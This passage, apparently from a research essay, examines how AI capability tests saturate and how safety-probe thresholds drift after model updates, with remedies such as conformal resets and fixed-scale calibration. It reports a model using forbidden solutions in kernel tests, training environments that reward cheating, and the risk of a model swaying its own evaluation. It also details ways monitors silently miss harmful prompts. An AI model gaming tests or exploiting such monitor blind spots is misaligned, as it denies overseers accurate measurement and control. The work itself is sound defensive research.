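Many of these are rule-out tests, in which the developer chooses tasks that any model with a certain dangerous capability should be able to do. A score below the pass mark is therefore evidence that the model lacks the capability. A score above it is only weak evidence that the model has the capability, because models without it may also be able to do the tasks.

Suppose a developer starts with a 20% estimate that a new model has the capability. If 98% of models with the capability and 60% of models without it would reach the pass mark, a score below the mark lowers the estimate to about 1%, and a score above it raises the estimate to only 29%. If the next generation is so good at the test tasks that 95% of models without the capability reach the mark, a score above it leaves the estimate at about 20%, and scores below it are too rare to be much use.

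In the terms used for monitors, the test's false-positive rate has risen from 60% to 95%, so the test fails closed. This is safer than failing open if the developer treats every model above the mark as possibly dangerous. But eventually every new model will score above the mark, and the developer will have to look for other evidence.

### The marks that Claude Opus 4.6 reached

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the safety report for a model released that February, gives both pass marks and scores for capability tests. Anthropic's policy required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The automated tests for this threshold were two suites of AI research tasks. Anthropic also had a lower threshold, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It tested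 for this with hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in published software.

| Test | Pass mark | Expert time the mark represents | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite 1: speeding up kernels | 100× | 1 to 8 hours | 427× and 190× |
| Suite 1: speeding up language-model training | 4× | 4 to 8 hours | 34× |
| Suite 1: improving a weaker model on a text-based task | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 |
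| Suite 1: training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 4 hours | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
| Suite 1: forecasting, medium variant | Error of 5.8 or less | 8 hours | 5.76 |
| Suite 1: forecasting, hard variant | Error of 5.3 or less | Not given | 5.86 (not reached) |
| Suite 1: complex tests of a new compiler | 90% | 40 hours | 65.83% (not reached) |
| Suite 2: small research projects | 0.6 | Not given | 0.6124 |
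| Hard SWE-bench problems | 22.5 of 45 | Over 1 hour per problem | 21.24 (not reached) |

Kernels are small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Opus 4.6's best kernel speedup was 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, and 427× with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200× speedup takes an expert about 8 hours and a 300× speedup about 40. Changing the scaffold moved the model from just under the 8-hour level to well past the 40-hour level. A developer who tests only with an old scaffold could badly underestimate a new model.

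Whether a model reaches a pass mark also depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score. This is the cautious choice for a test meant to rule out a capability, but it makes the mark easier to reach. A model with a 3% chance of reaching a mark in one attempt has a 60% chance of reaching it at least once in 30.

Anthropic concluded that the first suite had saturated or nearly so, and discontinued all of it, including the two tests whose pass marks had not been reached. One unreached mark is enough to rule out a capability if every model with that capability would reach it. It is doubtful that every such model would do so on tasks this specific, since an entry-level AI researcher may never need to write a compiler. The kernel results also suggest that a better scaffold might have raised the other scores.

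The SWE-bench result may instead understate what the model can do. Opus 4.6 solved 47% of the hard problems on average, just under the required 50%, and its predecessor Opus 4.5 did about as well. On other tests, Opus 4.6 reached marks equivalent to about 8 hours of expert work, but someone who looked only at this one might conclude that it can't do most tasks of a few hours. Faulty problems are one possible cause. If the graders for five of the 45 problems rejected correct solutions, a model would have to solve an average of 22.5 of the remaining 40, or 56%, to reach the mark. The test would then fail open, because a model could be capable enough to pass and still fall short. Anthropic did not depend on this test because it had already put the precautions for the lower threshold in place.

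### A survey in place of a score

Opus 4.6 had reached most of the automated pass marks, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better scaffolds and tools could probably make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reports that none of them believed this.

At first, eleven people said it was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that conflicted with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

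Anthropic does not report asking the other eleven about their answers, though it is reasonable to follow up on surprising ones. If some of the eleven had imagined a harder threshold than the intended one, a follow-up could have changed their answers too. The survey also had no pass mark. Anthropic says it would expect a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most areas of its research, so it is unclear whether even five positive answers out of 16 would have put the model over the threshold.

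Anthropic said its case that the model had not crossed the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model, and that models in the near future would very probably cross it. It also prepared a sabotage risk report of the kind its policy requires for models that do cross the threshold.

### A biology mark that moved

Anthropic changed the pass mark for one of its biology trials between models. In the trial, experts used a model to help them write a laboratory protocol for a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18, with fewer failures indicating a more helpful model. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 would be an important sign of growing capability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the mark to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory.

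| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

None of the models reaches either mark, so the change did not affect the verdict, but it more than doubled Opus 4.6's distance from the mark, from 2.1 failures to 4.8. The time limits are a bigger problem for comparing models. Failures fall steadily as the time allowed increases, so the extra days could explain the whole ranking. Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions may account for some of the differences.

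Other biology tests had pass marks based on human performance. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 22.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. On questions about creative biology, people with doctorates scored 14% on a subset and the model scored 60.3% overall. Anthropic did not treat the creative biology result as strong evidence either way, because it could not say what score would indicate danger.

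### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that looks harder to saturate because it expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, which has no maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

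METR has people do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks.

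To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in its early 2026 suite take a person 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR reported an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. A pass mark of 40 hours would have been useless then, because the suite could hardly distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon.

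METR's estimates become imprecise well before they reach the ceiling of the task suite. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the suite's hardest tasks. That interval is too wide to show whether the model was above or below a pass mark of 8, 16 or 40 hours.

### Horizons that change while the model stays the same

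A model's time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured some older models. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports the results.

| Model | Horizon with the old suite | Horizon with the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
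| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5 would have been below a three-hour pass mark in the old suite and above it in the new one. Most of the changes are within METR's wide confidence intervals. METR also moved to new testing software, but attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which would change the quantity being estimated.

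The analysis can also change the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. It warns that results depend more on modelling choices as the task suite saturates.

The human times are also uncertain, because METR measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed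 by less than 10% in every variation. The measure is therefore much better suited to following a trend than to deciding whether one model has reached a pass mark.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly the same models would therefore meet pass marks of 5 and 25 minutes, but this would not hold for two marks with the same ratio at longer times.

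### Why a 99% horizon could read zero

Someone delegating important work to a model may care more about 99% reliability than 50%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it. If 2% of the tasks at every length had a faulty grader that rejected correct answers, even a perfect model would score only 98% at any length. Every model's 99% horizon would then be zero because of grading errors, although the figure would look like a measurement of the models.

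METR's curve would hide this by giving a positive 99% horizon instead of zero, because its formula forces the chance of success towards 100% for very short tasks. The assumed shape of the curve would largely determine that horizon.

METR's suite also had too few tasks to show a 99% success rate at a given task length. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 299 independent tasks of similar length, all completed without a failure, the same number of cases as for a 1% limit on false alarms. The suite had 228 tasks across all lengths.

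### What evaluators and developers did next

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models have plenty of room to improve on a test like this, but its pass mark depends on what the judges consider useful.

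Models are nearing the top scores on other suites too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's model does without writing out its reasoning. The model came close to saturating the suite, so the estimated time horizon has a wide range, from 8 minutes to an hour.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data published by OpenAI and in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to compare the length of tasks models complete inside those companies with extrapolations of METR's time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the extrapolations come from general benchmark scores. But if the gap is anywhere near that size, a pass mark of 8 hours on METR's tasks could correspond to well under an hour of a company's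 ordinary research.

Fewer of Anthropic's decisions now depend on exactly where a model crosses a threshold. *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore treats Opus 5 as if it could, and applies the corresponding protections. It says that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once protections are in place. Anthropic still decides whether models cross its higher thresholds, using expert testing and outside assessments as well as automated scores.

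The higher threshold for AI research seems to have changed as well. In February, Anthropic thought that models would probably soon be able to replace an entry-level researcher. In July, it said that the stronger Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. These statements are compatible because the second sets a higher standard. The verdict was "not crossed" both times, so someone who read only the verdicts could miss the difference.

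A later Anthropic card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (which use the same underlying model), includes a test of manipulation. To reach the second tier, a model must be able to build relationships, exploit trust, and run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. In July, a version of Opus 5 without safeguards fell well short of running such a campaign. The corresponding version of Mythos 5.1 could carry out the operations, and it saturated the test. Anthropic concluded that the model had not conclusively passed the second tier, because nobody had established how well it worked on real people.

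Ruling out a capability requires evidence that the model lacks it, and a saturated test can't provide that evidence. Anthropic relied instead on the lack of proof that the model had the capability. Its conclusion may be correct, but the test no longer supports it.

### How silent are these failures?

Most of these failures are known because the developers and evaluators reported them. Anthropic, for example, said that its tests no longer provided useful evidence. A saturated capability test is easier to notice than a monitor whose scores have fallen below its threshold, because the test's scores are above the pass mark.

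Errors that keep a score low are harder to notice. If Anthropic had used only the standard scaffold, it would have reported a 190× kernel speedup, with no sign that 427× was possible. Faulty graders, which have been suggested as a cause of the SWE-bench result, would be equally hard to notice.

Checks on the tests can also go out of date. Anthropic found that about half of the computer-use environments in Mythos 5.1's training either rewarded some form of cheating or had weaknesses that made cheating possible. Older models had been unable to exploit these weaknesses, and the company had not repeated the check with newer ones. These were training tasks, not capability tests, but both depend on automatic graders, and a grader that showed no problems when checked with one model can give false scores to the next.

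Reports can omit failures that the developer noticed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card leaves out the biology tests that had already saturated with Opus 4.5. That makes sense for a long document, but a reader who sees only the remaining tests gets a more favourable picture of how well the pass marks still work.

Public reports also can't show how common the problem is, because they contain only the failures that someone noticed and chose to publish. A developer with outdated pass marks and less thorough reports would appear to have no problem.

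### Possible remedies

Harder tasks, the obvious response, may soon be saturated and are expensive to develop. METR released its expanded suite at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the suite as nearly saturated. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that human attempts alone, two at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

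Longer tasks require more human time. METR estimated that models' time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, replacing 32-hour tasks with 128-hour tasks would keep a suite useful for about nine more months and raise the human time required to 12,800 hours. Harder tasks are still worth having because they can keep a rule-out test informative for a while, but a developer would need to start on the next set almost immediately.

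Human baselines make a score easier to interpret. A 4× speedup means more to a reader who knows that an expert needs 4 to 8 hours to achieve it. But the baselines do not show whether reaching the human level is dangerous. For example, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice the expert average on the virology questions, yet Anthropic still judged it to be below its higher biology threshold.

Evaluators can also read transcripts of the model's attempts, which helps to explain a score. Anthropic had Claude compare the results of different models and found that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, which makes a score too high. In other cases, the model had kept changing solutions that already worked and introduced bugs, which makes a score too low. METR also uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating in its runs, and several people then review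 the suspicious ones.

Transcripts remain useful after a test is saturated because two models with the same top score may have reached it in very different ways. But transcripts can't show whether a model would succeed at tasks harder than any in the test. The model reviewing the transcripts could also make mistakes. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation by doing such work.

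Overall judgement has no ceiling, since experts can consider any evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators used Anthropic's internal information to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

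Judgements can also drift. Anthropic warned that comparing each model with its predecessors on the creative biology questions could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide that an important threshold has been crossed. The same could happen to staff surveyed about each new model. If their idea of an entry-level researcher's work shifts as AI takes over the easier parts, they could keep answering "not yet" for a long time.

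Developers can also act before a test shows whether a model has reached a threshold, as Anthropic did with its sabotage report and its biological protections. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting early makes an outdated pass mark less dangerous, but it means applying some precautions to models that don't need them. It also works only if suitable precautions already exist. If the next level of protection would take a year to build, the developer still needs a way to tell how close its models are to needing it.

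## Tests of methods for detecting and resetting a stale threshold

Resetting a monitor's threshold takes far less work than building a new capability test. A developer who has kept the benign prompts used to set the old threshold can use them to check it after an update and to replace it. In Shire and Kim's study, doing both takes one pass of 1,000 prompts through the new model. The developer needs the prompts themselves because their old scores contain no information about the new model.

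### Checking whether an update moved the rate

Shire and Kim compared several checks that need no new labels. They tested every second layer of each model in the nine comparisons from the first phase of their study, which gave 156 cases. In an average random split of the prompts, the update at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate in about 103 of these cases.

| Check | What it compares before and after the update | Data needed | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
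|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count | Benign prompts at or above the threshold | Stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimated rate | Mean and standard deviation of benign scores | Stored benign prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | All benign scores | Stored benign prompts | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule | Ranking of harmful and benign prompts | Stored prompts with labels | 1.9% | 100% |

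The direct count makes mistakes because the top 1% of 1,000 prompts is only ten prompts. If the true rate has risen to exactly 2%, a sample of 1,000 prompts contains fewer than 20 flags nearly half the time, and the check misses the doubling. It would almost always catch a rise to 5%.

The estimated-rate check uses all the scores instead of only the highest ones. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores on the old model (μ₀ and σ₀) and on the new one (μ₁ and σ₁). It then treats both sets of scores as normally distributed and calculates how much the share above the threshold T has changed:

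G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and benign scores had a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 before the update. Under a normal distribution, 0.98% of scores would be above the threshold. If the update changes the mean to −2.6 and the standard deviation to 1.6, that share rises to 2.6%. G is then about 2.7, so the check raises an alarm.

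Real benign scores are not exactly normally distributed, but the numerator and denominator of the ratio contain similar errors, which partly cancel. Shire and Kim also judged the check by the false-positive rate on separate benign prompts, to test whether it worked beyond the prompts it used. Its accuracy varied between models. Between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the check caught on average only one of about three damaged layers. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it raised false alarms on two of the three undamaged layers. On Shire and Kim's fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, it flagged 95.9% of damaged cases and cleared 98.8% of undamaged cases.

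The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new benign scores. It detects the most damage but also raises an alarm on nearly half of the harmless updates, because it responds to changes anywhere on the scale. With 1,000 scores on each side and a 5% significance level, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations triggers an alarm. If the scores are normal, that shift raises the threshold's false-positive rate from 1% to only about 1.5%.

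False alarms matter more when most updates are harmless. If 20 of 100 updates damaged the threshold, the estimated-rate check would catch about 18 of them and raise about 8 false alarms. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would catch 19 and raise about 37 false alarms, enough that a team might start to ignore it.

A check also has its own cutoff, which can be badly placed. Shire and Kim tried average thresholded confidence, other researchers' method for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data. It flagged only 47.9% of the damaged cases, yet it separated damaged from undamaged cases slightly better than the estimated-rate check did (AUROC 0.965 versus 0.952). A different cutoff would probably have made it much better at flagging damage.

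The AUROC rule, which applies the staleness criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, flagged only two of the 156 cases.

Comparing the models' activations directly is no more reliable. Shire and Kim measured the similarity between the old and new activations, where a score of 1 means they differ at most by rotation and overall scaling. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate more than tripled.

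### Choosing a new threshold from the new scores

After an update, the developer should carry over the target rate and let the threshold change. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a standard rule for this in their work on detecting adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. The developer sorts the scores of n benign inputs from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where

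k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the target rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags any later input that scores above the threshold. Such thresholds are called conformal.

With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, so k is 991. The 991st lowest of 1,000 scores is the tenth highest. Shire and Kim's simpler rule gives the same score when there are no ties.

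The 1,000 scores divide the scale into 1,001 gaps, counting the open ends. A new benign score is equally likely to fall into each gap, and ten of the gaps lie above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 10/1,001, just under 1%.

The rule needs at least 99 prompts for a 1% target. With 99 prompts, k is 99 and the threshold is the highest score. With 98 prompts, the formula gives 99 × 0.99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99, but there is no 99th score, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm.

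The argument about gaps assumes exchangeability, which means that the stored scores and the new score were equally likely to arrive in any order. Scores from the old model violate this assumption after an update, so the developer has to score the stored prompts again with the new model. The assumption also fails when the stored prompts no longer resemble the monitor's traffic, and scoring them again does not fix that.

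The guarantee also holds only on average across the sets of prompts the developer might have collected. With 99 prompts, the true false-positive rate exceeds 1% for about 37% of such sets (0.99⁹⁹), and lower rates for the other sets balance this out. Gao's stricter rule makes exceeding the target less likely, which is why it needs 299 cases for the same target.

Resetting a stale threshold has worked well in tests. Across Shire and Kim's nine first-phase comparisons, thresholds reset on stored benign prompts gave average false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.02 times the target, even after the Mistral update that had raised the rate about fifteenfold. New benign prompts from the same source worked about as well, giving rates of 0.96 to 1.02 times the target.

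The method can also be used with nonlinear probes. Shire and Kim repeated the test with a small neural network as the probe. The network's old threshold at least doubled the false-positive rate in seven of the nine comparisons, and resetting it brought the rate within a factor of two of the target in all nine.

Yun and colleagues tested their rule on ordinary images and on images changed in style or quality. On ordinary images, a threshold set on 5,000 benign images with a 5% target flagged 5.58% of another 5,000, a difference that could be due to chance. On changed images, old thresholds could flag too many benign images. Thresholds reset on benign images of the new kind flagged 4.50% to 5.36% across five such changes.

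According to Shire and Kim's description of *The Base Case*, resetting the threshold restored the old rate only when the stored benign prompts came from the population for which the developers had checked the threshold. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering, because corrupted prompts can make the reset threshold far too lenient.

### Giving every score a fixed meaning

Some detectors have many customers, each with a different threshold. One customer may block requests automatically and tolerate very few false alarms, while another only adds notes to a log. Resetting a single threshold after an update helps only the customers who use that threshold.

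*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method that keeps the meaning of every score constant. Cisco, where Berlin works, published the code in July 2026. In the announcement's example, a customer chooses a tier that flags about 1 in 1,000 requests, and retraining the detector should not silently change that rate to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

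At each release, the developer runs a large set of benign inputs through the new detector and sorts their scores. The method then assigns each score the false-positive rate it would produce as a threshold, and uses a curve to fill in the rates between observed scores. Finally, it maps these rates to a scale that never changes.

| False-positive rate | Score on the fixed scale |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
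| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.70 |
| 0.001% | 0.85 |
| 0.0001% | 0.95 |

Between these points, the scale follows the logarithm of the rate, so a rate of 0.3% becomes a score of about 0.40. A customer who blocks at 0.50 can keep that number through every update. The developer ships a new translation curve with each model, in a file smaller than 200 kilobytes.

Labelling the k-th highest of n scores with a rate of k/n is slightly wrong, because a new benign input exceeds that score with an average probability of k/(n + 1), by the same gap argument as before. Berlin uses a similar correction based on the median. With 50,000 benign inputs and a rate of 0.1%, the median correction changes the label by only 0.6% of its value, while the margin of error from sampling is about 28%.

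Berlin tested the method on a public set of credit-card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to fit the curve and another 139,315 to check it. The realised rates were 10.05%, 1.02% and 0.10% for targets of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. For a target of 0.01%, the rate was 0.0093%, but this is based on 13 transactions, so the true rate could be from 0.005% to 0.016%.

The test shows that the curve holds on new data from the same source. It uses a single fraud detector, so it doesn't compare two releases, and it doesn't use a language model. Shire and Kim's results are better evidence that the approach would still work after an update, since a reset threshold is one point on such a curve.

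The fixed scale relies on extrapolation for rates lower than the benign sample can measure, and Berlin advises collecting more data instead of using that part of the curve. If legitimate traffic changes, every point on the scale becomes wrong. Cisco also notes that a policy combining several detectors needs its own measurement. For example, blocking a request when either of two detectors scores 0.50 could flag from 0.1% to 0.2% of benign requests, depending on how often both detectors flag the same ones.

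### Small samples and tied scores

Averages overstate the accuracy of a single reset. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, the true rate at the new threshold lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases, even if the prompts represent the traffic perfectly.

Berlin gives a simple formula for the number of benign inputs needed. If p is the target rate and r is the acceptable relative error, then

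n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

The formula sets two standard deviations of the measured rate equal to the acceptable error, rp. The standard deviation is about √(p/n) when p is small.

| Target rate | Within 50% of target | Within 25% of target | Within 10% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026) measured this scatter on a watermark detector in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*. A watermark biases a model's choice of words towards a secret list, and the detector tests whether a text contains unusually many words from that list. The researchers set a threshold on 200 texts without a watermark, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and tested it on another 800. Over 20 random splits, the rate averaged 4.84%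 but ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%.

The false-positive rates had a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points, close to the 1.7 expected from random sampling, so chance explains most of the scatter. The detection rate averaged 77.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A team that resets its threshold on 200 examples after every update could see its false-positive rate go from 3% to 8% solely because it used different examples.

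Tied scores cause a different error, because a threshold can't separate inputs with the same score. Suppose a developer has 1,000 benign inputs and can accept 50 false alarms. If 30 inputs score above 80 and another 40 score exactly 80, a threshold of 80 would flag 70. The developer has to use 81, which flags only 30. The other 20 false alarms go unused, and the monitor misses every harmful input that scores 80.

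Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three language models that scored text in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and noted that tied scores can keep such models below the permitted false-positive rate. At a permitted rate of 5%, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Kimi K3's unused allowance of false positives may explain part of this gap, but not all of it, because the probe also had the better AUROC over false-positive rates up to 10%.

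Berlin reports an extreme case in the credit-card data, where 24 legitimate transactions share the highest score. The lowest possible rate above zero would then be 0.04%. That conflicts with the reported rate of 0.01% on the same data, or about six transactions.

### Methods that hold something else constant

Some repairs do not need a stored set of benign prompts, or keep the old threshold and correct the probe's inputs. Shire and Kim tested three of these repairs on the same updates. The table gives rates as multiples of the target.

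| Method | What it holds constant | Data used | Resulting false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset on stored prompts | Share of benign prompts flagged | Stored benign prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Quantile transfer | Share of all traffic flagged | Traffic with 1% harmful prompts before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Quantile transfer | Share of all traffic flagged | Traffic that goes from 1% to 5% harmful | 0.12 to 0.31 |
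| Restandardisation | Average score of the reference prompts | Prompts that are half harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Restandardisation | Average score of the reference prompts | Traffic with 1% harmful prompts | 4.7 to 24.4 |
| Realignment | Probe, threshold and approximate old activations | The same prompts run through both models | Often off by a factor of more than 1.5 |

Quantile transfer uses unlabeled live traffic. The developer notes what share of traffic the old threshold flagged and chooses a new threshold that flags the same share. This works as long as the mix of traffic stays the same.

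Quantile transfer keeps the share of flagged traffic fixed, so when attacks become more common, the monitor catches a smaller fraction of them while the number of alarms looks normal. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, and the monitor flags 1% of benign prompts and 40% of harmful ones. It then flags about 1.4% of all traffic. If the harmful share rises to 25%, a threshold that still flags 1.4% of traffic can catch at most 5.6% of the harmful prompts. The measured detection rates in this situation were 3.7% to 6.6%.

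Restandardisation repairs the probe's rescaling step by measuring each activation's mean and spread again on the updated model. It keeps the weights w, the constant b and the threshold.

The choice of prompts matters because rescaled activations always average zero over the prompts that supply the new means, so the average score of those prompts is exactly b. If half of them are harmful, as in the probe's training data, b lies between the typical benign and harmful scores. If 99% are benign, the average benign score rises to about b, much closer to the threshold.

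On such traffic, the false-positive rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target in the comparisons that used Aegis prompts, and 22 and 24 times the target in the two that used WildGuardMix. In eight of nine comparisons, the result was worse than leaving the probe alone. A reference set with only benign prompts caused the same kind of error, although a developer needs exactly this kind of set to reset a threshold.

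Realignment fits a map from the new model's activations to the old model's, then feeds the mapped activations to the unchanged probe. It needs both models' activations on the same prompts, but no labels. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, realignment repaired all 111 stale cases. A case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of about 0.86, the same as before the update. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations failed badly, so the successful maps had captured a real correspondence between the models.

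Shire and Kim tested whether realignment also restores the false-positive rate, using nine comparisons from each phase of their study and nine fine-tuned models. After realignment, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases when the map was fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and in 13 when the map was limited to rotations and reflections. The AUROC stayed within the staleness criteria every time.

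A map can be accurate for typical prompts but misplace the few that score near the threshold. Ridge regression also pulls its estimates towards the average, which could narrow the spread of scores. Shire and Kim tested predictions based on this idea and got mixed results, so the cause remains uncertain.

The frozen probes in these 27 cases already had a good AUROC, so realignment could do little to improve it. Realignment is more useful when an update has moved the signal away from the probe's weights, as in Duan's stale cases. The developer would then need to realign the activations before resetting the threshold.

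### Detection after a reset

Resetting the threshold restores the share of benign prompts the monitor flags, but the share of harmful prompts it catches can still fall. After the base-to-instruct update of Mistral-7B, the monitor caught 62.6% of harmful WildGuardMix prompts at the reset threshold, down from 71.3% before the update. Detection also fell on Aegis prompts. In Shire and Kim's other seven first-phase comparisons, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

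To notice such a loss, the developer needs enough reliably labeled harmful examples to measure the change. A detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 examples and about 13 with 50. Stored attacks also become less representative as attackers change their methods. This is one reason Berlin bases the fixed scale on benign traffic alone and leaves detection to a separate test.

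Detection can also fall for only one kind of harm. Shire and Kim deliberately created updates that lowered the scores of one category of harmful prompts. For one of three categories, three of the five strongest updates cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Resetting the threshold did not restore the lost detection.

A set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed all three cases. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the results of the attack, so it still needs an independent test. It was better at detecting a loss than at measuring it. Its estimates were within a factor of 1.5 in only five of nine cases. It covers only the categories for which the developer has examples.

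### How developers set thresholds for their probes

Two developers have published the procedures behind their probe thresholds, and only one of them aims for a fixed false-positive rate.

Kramár and colleagues, who developed probes for Google's Gemini, choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. They give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. The data for choosing the threshold contain only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so in practice the threshold minimises

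50 × (false-positive rate) + 5 × (share of attacks missed)

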